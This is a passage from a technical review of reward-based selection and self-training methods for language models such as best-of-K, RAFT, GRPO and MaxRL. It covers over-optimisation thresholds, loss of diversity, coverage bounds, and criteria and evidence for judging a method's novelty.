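If correct responses score higher on average but the scores of incorrect ones vary more, selection helps at small $K$ and becomes harmful somewhere around $K^{*}$. This threshold is very sensitive to the spread of the incorrect scores, $\sigma_w$. When correct responses score 1 higher on average and $\sigma_c = 1$, $K^{*}$ falls from about 260 to 23 to 7 as $\sigma_w$ rises from 1.3 to 1.4 to 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide, especially when $K^{*}$ is small, because it ignores the pass rate and relies on an approximation for large $K$.

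Yano and colleagues used highly ranked public reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, a combination that can cause over-optimisation. Their method estimates the two distributions from the scores alone and stops sampling once it passes $K^{*}$. This improved accuracy where over-optimisation occurred but did not help where more samples were still useful.

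Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler change: drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top $1/M$. With 32 samples and $M = 8$, that means one of the top four. Any response then becomes at most about 8 times as likely as before, however many samples the program draws. The same rule would be easy to add to RAFT, but it would slow progress per round. Khalaf and colleagues instead pick each response with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, and they use examples with known true rewards to tune how strongly the reward affects the choice.

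Sriraman and Block also prove that plain best-of-K, with K well chosen, is close to optimal for win rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had earlier proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it is not optimal for average true reward. The two results are compatible because a disastrous response counts as only one loss in a win rate but lowers an average in proportion to how bad it is. The win-rate result therefore gives little reassurance about the severity of reward errors.

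### What repeated selection does to variety

Even a flawless reward does not prevent variety from shrinking. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop that already runs on the internet. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures per prompt, users pick one, and the picked pictures end up in datasets for later models. In their analysis, a user chooses among K outputs with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs. They prove that each round satisfies

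$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in reward, so it shrinks as the loop removes differences in reward between outputs. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions as in the first model. For very large $K$, $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, so the restraining penalty weakens with every round.

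With a verifier, every correct response has the highest reward, so the ideal loop would lose only the wrong solutions. The falling entropy of RAFT++ suggested that real training loses correct ones too, and chance is one plausible reason. Suppose a model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and the loop keeps 10 correct responses. They split evenly only 25% of the time. A model that fitted an uneven split exactly would start the next round from it. Since both methods earn the same reward, the reward would not restore the balance, and after enough rounds one method would disappear.

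Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, give another reason variety can be lost, using a toy model in which reasoning is a path through a tree. Comparing 3.9 with 3.11 may need only a familiar left-to-right routine, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires arithmetic. Both paths are valid, but the familiar one succeeds on more questions. Bu and colleagues prove that RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, all without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of the rarer path towards zero. The model then fails on questions that only this path can solve. They warn against applying the result directly to large models.

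Dong and colleagues measured the share of distinct two-word sequences in the test responses. It was 0.250 for the SFT model, 0.258 after RAFT at a temperature of 1 with K = 32, and 0.230 after RAFT at a temperature of 0.7 with K = 8. These figures give limited reassurance about variety because they count word pairs across the responses to thousands of different prompts. A model could score well while giving nearly the same answer every time to any one prompt, and the next round of selection needs variety within a prompt.

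Selection can also distort features that are not explicitly part of the reward. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, produced 50,000 images per round, and the program kept 2,500. The reward was a classifier's confidence, regardless of the class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven over ten rounds, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A reward model slightly more confident about one style of writing could have the same effect on text.

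### Real data and mastered prompts

When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts real images with one part selected images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Their theory gives an amount of real data that guarantees this kind of stability. With λ selected examples for every real one, and λ below $1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$.

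The condition amounts to keeping selected samples below 1/K of the training data, which is 25% for Midjourney's four pictures and about 3% for K = 32. RAFT trains only on selected responses, so it is far from meeting the condition for the guarantee, although adding less real data than the condition requires may still help in practice.

A later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), considers an attacker who manipulates part of the selection, and finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to defend against it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that preferences are fixed, since people get used to what a model shows them. Without outside data, a single output comes to dominate their loop, and which one does depends on its initial advantage. With enough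 outside data, the loop always settles into the same stable state. Their work matters for developers who keep retraining a reward model on users' latest preferences, because the language model's outputs may have shaped those preferences.

Dropping prompts that the model has already mastered takes less compute. Those prompts mostly reward the model's usual reasoning, while on harder ones a rare line of reasoning may be the only one that earns a reward. Bu and colleagues prove in their toy model that rejecting easy questions helps preserve rare reasoning, as does a KL penalty. GRPO already ignores prompts whose sampled responses are all correct, but RAFT has no such mechanism. There is little practical evidence for adding one, and filtering prompts by difficulty did not help RFT in Chaudhry's experiment.

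### Coverage: what selection can reach

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that everything best-of-K returns is something the base model wrote. This limits rare exploits and rare insights alike. If a correct response has probability $p$, the chance that K samples include at least one is $1-(1-p)^K$, or about $1-e^{-Kp}$ when $p$ is small. With K = 32, the numbers are:

| Pass rate | Chance of any success | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
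|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 29 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, 97 prompts out of 100 yield no correct answer. A method with a verifier skips these prompts, while RAFT with a reward model trains on the best-scoring wrong answer, which is worse than skipping them.

The general term for this is coverage, which describes how well the base model's samples represent the responses of a better policy $\pi^{*}$. Huang and colleagues measure it by

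$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If $\pi^{*}$ is the base model restricted to correct responses, it makes each of them $1/p$ times as likely as the base model does, so $C = 1/p$. If $\pi^{*}$ solves problems in a way the base model never would, $C$ is infinite.

Coverage and reward errors interact. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that once K is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-K falls short of $\pi^{*}$ by at most about

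$$\frac{C}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

where ε is the typical error of the reward model on the base model's responses. The first term shrinks as K grows, because good responses turn up more often. The second grows, because badly overrated ones do too. The best K is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so rarer good responses call for more samples, and more samples call for a better reward model. On GSM8K with a public reward model, the accuracy of best-of-K did rise and then fall, as the bound allows.

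### Self-improvement as sharpening

Coverage suggests a modest view of self-training, known as sharpening, in which the model gains no new abilities. Training makes the model more likely to write good responses it could already produce, so that one attempt does what used to take many. For this to work, good responses must turn up often enough to be sampled, the scorer must recognise them, and the improvement must carry over to new prompts.

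The choice of scorer matters most when the model scores its own samples. In the simplified self-rewarding loop of the previous section, training only made the most likely answer more likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and the correct answer and two other wrong answers 20% of the time each. Two rounds of that loop would cut the correct answer's share to 5%. A verifier would prevent this, because an answer with a 20% share would almost certainly appear among K = 32 samples, and the verifier would select it.

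Much of the evidence fits this picture. Compared with the base model, Chaudhry's GRPO models solved many more problems on the first attempt but slightly fewer within 64 attempts. MaxRL fits less well, since it usually beat the base model even with many attempts. Training on some problems can evidently raise the pass rate on others that the model almost never solved. Sharpening is therefore an incomplete description of what happens across many prompts, though it fairly describes what happens to a single one.

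### Extending the reach

Drawing more samples per hard prompt can solve fewer prompts than spreading the same number of samples over more prompts of equal difficulty. Suppose 32,000 samples are available and each prompt has a pass rate of 0.001. Drawing 32 samples for each of 1,000 prompts solves about 32 prompts, while drawing 1,000 samples for each of 32 prompts solves about 20, although the expected number of correct responses is 32 in both cases. Extra samples per prompt are therefore worthwhile when hard prompts are scarce and the samples would otherwise go to easy ones. GVM-RAFT is designed to make this kind of reallocation.

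Hints and easier prompts raise the pass rate itself. If a model gets each step of a three-step problem right 10% of the time, its pass rate is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 32 samples is 3%. Putting the first step in the prompt raises the pass rate to 1% and the chance of a success to 28%. With two steps given, that chance is 97%. Easier prompts work more slowly but leave no hint to remove afterwards. If practice on one-step problems raises the model's success rate on each step from 10% to 30%, the pass rate on the full problem becomes 2.7%, and the chance of a success in 32 samples becomes 58%. With hints, as already seen with STaR, the model may reach the given answer by faulty reasoning and then train on that reasoning.

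The remaining option is to stop relying on the model's own samples. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on its own highest-reward samples, which raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.21. When they used LLaMA-7B's highest-reward samples instead, GPT-Neo reached 0.74. LLaMA had already been through SFT on the preferred human-labelled responses and GPT-Neo had not, so some of the difference comes from that data rather than LLaMA's greater ability. They leave a second approach, sampling from the same model with a better prompt, for future study.

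## What separates a new method from an extension

Many methods in this family differ from an older one by a single term in the loss, a filter on the prompts or a different divisor. Papers usually present such methods as new, and reviewers often disagree. Both can be right, because "new" can refer to a method's design or to its results.

### Four terms

Published definitions of originality are loose. *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021), a survey of software for peer review, treats originality as a recombination of existing knowledge and accepts an incremental step if it moves other ideas forward. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) observes that "novelty" and "originality" are mostly interchangeable. Sorting training methods takes narrower terms:

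| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The same samples, selection rule and update under another name | SFT on the current policy's correct responses, known both as RAFT and as filtered SFT |
| Recombination | Known parts in a new combination | RAFT++, which adds PPO's clipping to RAFT |
| Extension | An old method plus a part that one can switch off | RRHF, which adds a ranking loss to SFT on the best response |
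| Advance | A method or result that does or explains something earlier work could not | SDPO, which learns from error messages before any sample succeeds |

"Renaming", "recombination" and "extension" describe how a method relates to older ones, while "advance" describes what it achieves. How new a method is therefore doesn't determine whether it is an advance, and even a recombination of older methods can be one.

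### What the venues ask for

Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, a paper can be original without introducing an entirely new method. New insight from evaluating existing methods counts, as does a new combination of existing techniques if the paper explains the reasoning behind it. The standard is higher for papers that propose a highly novel idea too large to validate in one paper and for papers that report a negative result. A negative result must contradict a widely held belief.

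*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the journal that published RAFT, does not allow reviewers to reject a paper because its method is not "novel enough". Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, the decision depends on whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing. Its reviewers can object to a lack of novelty, but they must name earlier work that appeared at least three months before the submission deadline. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that call a paper "not novel" without giving references. In its guidelines, ARR also tells reviewers that a method's simplicity is not a weakness.

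These rules can lead to different verdicts on the same paper. The objection that RAFT is expert iteration with a reward model would be relevant at NeurIPS, which asks how a work differs from previous contributions. At TMLR, it would matter only if the paper had claimed otherwise.

### How far reviewers agree

In *Are We Truly Innovating?*, Mostafa, Nguyen and Ahmadi (2026) studied 102,021 reviews of 37,899 papers submitted since 2022 to the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract the passages about novelty from each review, merge them into one assessment per paper, and score that assessment from −1 (not novel) to 2 (highly novel). Reviewers agreed about the novelty of 49.4% of the papers, split into a majority and a minority on 32.9%, and split evenly on 17.7%.

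The first figure overstates agreement because 6,778 of the papers had only one review. Without them, agreement falls to 38%, and chance could account for much of that. If every reviewer tossed a coin, about 29% of the remaining papers would still get a unanimous verdict. If every reviewer called 70% of papers novel at random, 39% would.

The labels also add some error. Mostafa and colleagues checked a sample of 500 papers with automatic measures of similarity and consistency. The summaries stayed close to the reviews, but the check does not show that a person would have given the same scores.

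In the published examples, reviewers who found little novelty often cited something specific, such as an existing dataset or a conclusion familiar since 2014. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, explains that "not novel" is a harder verdict to support than "novel" because it requires a particular earlier paper, not just a search that finds nothing similar. That earlier paper is harder to find when the method has been renamed. Someone who searched for "reward-ranked fine-tuning" in 2023 could easily have missed expert iteration and STaR.

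Language models do not yet solve this problem. Mostafa and colleagues reworded ten published papers and renamed their methods but kept the ideas. No general-purpose model they tested recognised more than four of the originals. Their own model, trained on reviews and able to search the literature, recognised nine. Stronger models also disagree with each other. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched for earlier work on 415 proposed experiments and labelled each experiment as equivalent to earlier work, a close variant of it, or distinct from it. Claude labelled 28 as close variants and GPT labelled 115. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.27, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

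Presentation may also affect whether a method is seen as new. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) analysed 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications*. Promotional language was associated with disagreement about novelty in moderately innovative papers, but had little connection with it in the most and least innovative ones. Most methods in this family are probably moderately innovative.

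### A dispute over recombination

In December 2023, ARR received a paper about training on preference pairs that needed no human labels. In each pair, the preferred response came from a stronger model, such as GPT-4, and the rejected response came from a weaker one, such as InstructGPT. The paper compared SLiC, DPO and SFT on this data and tested whether starting with the pairs that were easiest to tell apart helped.

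ACL ARR's *Meta Review of Paper1047 by Area Chair GREC* (2024) notes that most reviewers questioned the novelty of Paper1047 because it "only recombines existing strategies (SLiC, DPO)", but the area chair found the results useful and timely. The five reviewers gave overall scores between 2 and 3. One rated the paper's soundness as strong but called its lack of novelty the biggest problem. Another recommended accepting it as a short paper, and a third described it as a new method.

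The authors accepted that they had not proposed a new way to align models. They replied that the paper was an empirical study and that its findings about how to build pairs would help others, particularly because the experiments were expensive.

The complaint and the reply address different questions. The paper recombined known parts, but none of the five reviews cites an earlier paper that had made the same comparison. More damagingly, one reviewer pointed out that some models trained with DPO scored below a model trained by SFT on GPT-4's responses, although the introduction claimed a large advantage over continued SFT. The authors answered that DPO improved a model that had already been through SFT, while another pass of SFT did not. More experiments could settle that disagreement, but not the question of how much novelty a full-length paper needs.

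### Gains that shrank under fairer evaluation

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to check the evidence for a method before debating its novelty, the simplest being that the baseline may be weak. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) summarises Chandak and colleagues' replication of seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. Those papers gave the models much lower scores before training than other sources did, and the improvements disappeared when Chandak's team corrected this. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a method called CARE first appeared to add 4 to 6 points to plain REINFORCE in repeated self-training, but it added about 0 points to GRPO.

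Small tests also make scores less reliable. AIME has 30 problems, so if a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard deviation of 8.4 points across runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured variation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, and up to 8 points when the same model ran on different hardware. The reported leads of POPO and importance-weighted SFT are two and three AIME problems, or about 7 and 10 points, which is within the variation across seeds.

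Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models, with ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model they started from. In the retest, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the starting model scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR's gain held up. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 it scored 30.3% compared with the starting model's 22.3%. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved several models that had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The retest therefore casts doubt on particular claims but not on reinforcement learning in general.

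Some models improve for reasons unrelated to the method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations involve clipping and the strength of the starting model, and the question remains open. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that much of Qwen's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already achieved without the usual chat template.

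This affects the comparison of RAFT++ with GRPO, because Xiong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and included MATH-500 among their three benchmarks. Their LLaMA results are less likely to be affected. Chaudhry avoided this issue by generating new counting problems. When he trained with random rewards, accuracy on them fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

Benchmarks can also leave little room for improvement. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a benchmark's training set worked nearly as well as training on the test itself, so a better algorithm would have little left to gain on such a benchmark.

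*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of loss functions. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on the same data. No variant scored significantly higher than DPO on GSM8K after a correction for testing 19 variants. The best, ORPO, led by 4.1 points. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, scored 11.5 points lower than DPO at this size but had the highest score of all the methods tested at 7 billion parameters.

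Li concludes that changes to the loss are worth about one point, compared with about nine for the choice between fresh and stored samples. The nine-point figure agrees with much of the evidence on stale samples, but the one-point figure is less certain. DPO's scores varied so much between runs that a variant as steady as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test. Every method also used the same learning rate, so a loss that needs a different one would look worse than it is. Formatting affected the scores too. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict marking rule and 62.9% under a more lenient one.

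### Five tests

The following tests synthesize the reviewing criteria, evaluation studies and experiments in earlier sections. No venue uses them as a checklist.

1. Does some setting of the new method recover the old one?
2. Does the change alter the objective, the data or only the noise?
3. Does the gain survive equal numbers of samples and an equally tuned baseline?
4. Does an ablation, which removes one part and repeats the experiment, tie the gain to the new part?
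5. Does the method explain or do something that the old one could not?

**Recovering the old method.** If some setting turns a new method back into an old one, that setting identifies exactly what is new and supplies the right baseline. LiPO with all its weights set to 1 is DPO on every pair, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. But whether a method reduces to an old one is no measure of its merit. Relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds, yet it is one of the great advances in physics. A sufficiently general formula can also recover almost anything. Davis and Recht's average of $h(p)$ covers REINFORCE, GRPO and SFT on successes, which behave quite differently in training.

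A new method can differ from an existing one in its objective, its training data or the noise in its updates. Subtracting a fixed baseline in REINFORCE reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged, so plain REINFORCE could get the same benefit from more samples. More samples would not remove a difference in objective. If a method only reduces noise, its lead should therefore shrink as the number of samples per prompt (K) grows, which can be tested. The categories overlap, since a larger K in RAFT changes both the training data and the distribution that the policy learns. Reducing noise still matters when samples take a lot of compute to generate, and GVM-RAFT sped up learning mainly by doing so.

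Unless a new method and its baseline get equal samples and tuning, a gain may come from the budget rather than the method. RAFT outperformed PPO when RAFT could choose among 32 responses and PPO sampled one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that tuning any of these methods takes extensive trial and error, which makes the effect of a single change hard to measure. Whether two budgets are equal also depends on what is counted. OPSD generated far less text than GRPO, but it needed worked solutions. A method that works without much tuning has a real advantage, which perfect tuning of every baseline would hide.

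A reasonable standard is to give the baseline at least as many tuning runs as the new method and to publish both numbers. Chaudhry was stricter and tuned only the baseline. He also counted a difference as an effect only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between runs and had the same sign on a second, harder set of problems.

**Ablation.** New methods often change several things at once, and the part in the title may not be the one that helps. PRO's loss covers the whole ranking, but nearly all of its benefit came from contrasting the best response with the rest. Training with random rewards is a useful ablation because it removes only the information in the reward. Ablations can mislead when parts interact. Removing one part may leave the other settings badly tuned, which exaggerates the removed part's importance. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone may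 have little effect, which makes both look useless.

One test is whether the method provides a new ability or explanation. Other researchers can use an explanation even if they never adopt the method, and it stays useful after the method loses its benchmark lead. This is also the most subjective test. Explanations are easy to find once the results are in, and a claim that earlier methods could not do something often means that they would have needed more samples. A prediction that could have failed is stronger evidence. For example, the theory behind MaxRL predicts that more samples should bring it closer to ordinary maximum likelihood training, and this happened on ImageNet.

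### The tests applied to six methods

| New method and older one | Setting that recovers the older method | What changes | Gain in a fair comparison | Ablation | New ability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, expert iteration | Tree search as the expert, retraining from scratch | Data | Not tested | Not tested | Trains chat models with less memory than PPO |
| RRHF, RAFT | No ranking loss, new samples every round | Objective | Conflicting results, one round only | Supports it in one paper, not in another | Puts unseen responses in a better order |
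| RAFT++, RAFT | No probability ratios or clipping | Weight of stale samples | Yes, but one reported run each | Clipping is essential | Explains much of the gap to GRPO |
| Reinforce-Rej, REINFORCE | No filter on prompts | Noise, and the weight of prompts | Yes, but one reported run each | Supports dropping all-wrong prompts | Partly explains GRPO's lead |
| MaxRL, REINFORCE | K = 1 | Objective | Yes, on several tasks | Mostly supports it | Links REINFORCE to maximum likelihood |
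| OPSD, RAFT with a verifier | None, unless its signal changes | Signal for each token | Clear only for the smallest model | An important control is missing | Gives each token its own target |

RAFT combines expert iteration's loop with a reward model, and STaR had already applied that loop to language models. Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO but not with an earlier version of the loop, so their results cannot show an improvement over expert iteration. Their contribution was to show that the loop could train a chat model against a reward model using less memory than PPO, which was useful in 2023 even though it required no new principle.

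RRHF is an extension of RAFT only in a logical sense, because the two papers appeared in the same month. Under ARR's three-month rule, neither paper would have needed to include a comparison with the other. The ablations conflict, so RRHF's loss has much less support than the general idea of learning from how responses are ranked.

RAFT++ only recombines parts of RAFT and PPO, but it advances our understanding of GRPO. It removed most of GRPO's lead over selection without using failed responses. Before this comparison, one could easily have attributed the whole lead to GRPO's use of those responses. The exact share of the lead that RAFT++ removed is uncertain, because the comparison relied on single runs and a possibly contaminated benchmark.

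Reinforce-Rej looks like a pure reduction in noise, since it only drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. A short calculation shows that it also changes the objective. With rewards of 1 and −1 and K fresh responses per prompt, REINFORCE moves the policy on average along $2\nabla p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. All-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{K-1}\nabla p$ of this and all-right groups $p^{K-1}\nabla p$, which leaves

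$$\left(2 - p^{K-1} - (1-p)^{K-1}\right)\nabla p$$

With K = 4, the factor is 1.75 at a pass rate of 50% and about 1.03 at 1% or 99%. The all-wrong groups therefore provide nearly half of the average signal at a pass rate of 1%, because making failures less likely makes successes more likely. Dropping them loses that signal but greatly reduces noise, and it shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty. This helped in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but it might not with a large K, when the noise is smaller and all-wrong groups on hard prompts are rarer.

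MaxRL has the best claim to be an advance, even though RAFT with a verifier already comes close to its update. Tajwar and colleagues explained what the update maximises, introduced a version that also learns from failures, and gave evidence that it works better than GRPO and RLOO in several settings. The comparison with RLOO is more informative, because RLOO also samples K responses and subtracts a baseline but aims to maximise the average pass rate. Davis and Recht's doubt about whether the logarithm is the right objective remains unresolved.

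Of these methods, OPSD works least like RAFT, and the evidence for its benefit is the least settled. The main gap in that evidence is the lack of a control in which the teacher uses thinking mode but doesn't see the solution. If such a teacher worked just as well, showing it the solution, which is what makes the method new, would be unnecessary. SDPO has a stronger case than OPSD on tasks with written feedback.

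### When a simplification or a proof is the advance

The tests so far favour methods that add something, but removing a part can be just as informative if the result is as good. *JustRL* (He, 2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with one stage of reinforcement learning and fixed settings. One of them averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, while ProRL-V2, which used nine stages, changing settings and twice the computation, averaged 53.08%. Adding a common penalty for very long responses made the simple recipe worse, as did combining that penalty with a more lenient verifier.

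According to He, the novelty of the work may lie "in the absence of novelty". A lead of 1.8 points would be weak evidence that the simple recipe is better, but a simplification only has to match the complicated version for people to question the extra parts. The work is weaker as an explanation, since He says he cannot tell whether the settings, the dataset or the verifier made the recipe work. The experiments also cover only mathematics and two starting models of the same size.

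A proof that two methods are the same saves researchers from comparing them and lets results for one carry over to the other. For example, the proof that best-of-K is an exponential tilt with a different reward let Amini and colleagues optimise the best-of-K target with existing PPO software. Correcting a mistake can be equally valuable. Beirami and colleagues' counterexample to the KL formula for best-of-K would meet the demanding NeurIPS standard for negative results because it overturned a widely held belief, even though it produced no new training method.

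Such a proof applies only under its assumptions, which often include the source of the samples. Li cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that GRPO and DPO are theoretically equivalent, and says his own results partly contradict it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. But GRPO kept drawing fresh samples in his experiment, while DPO trained on stored pairs. Two mathematically equivalent losses can still produce different models if one trains on older data.
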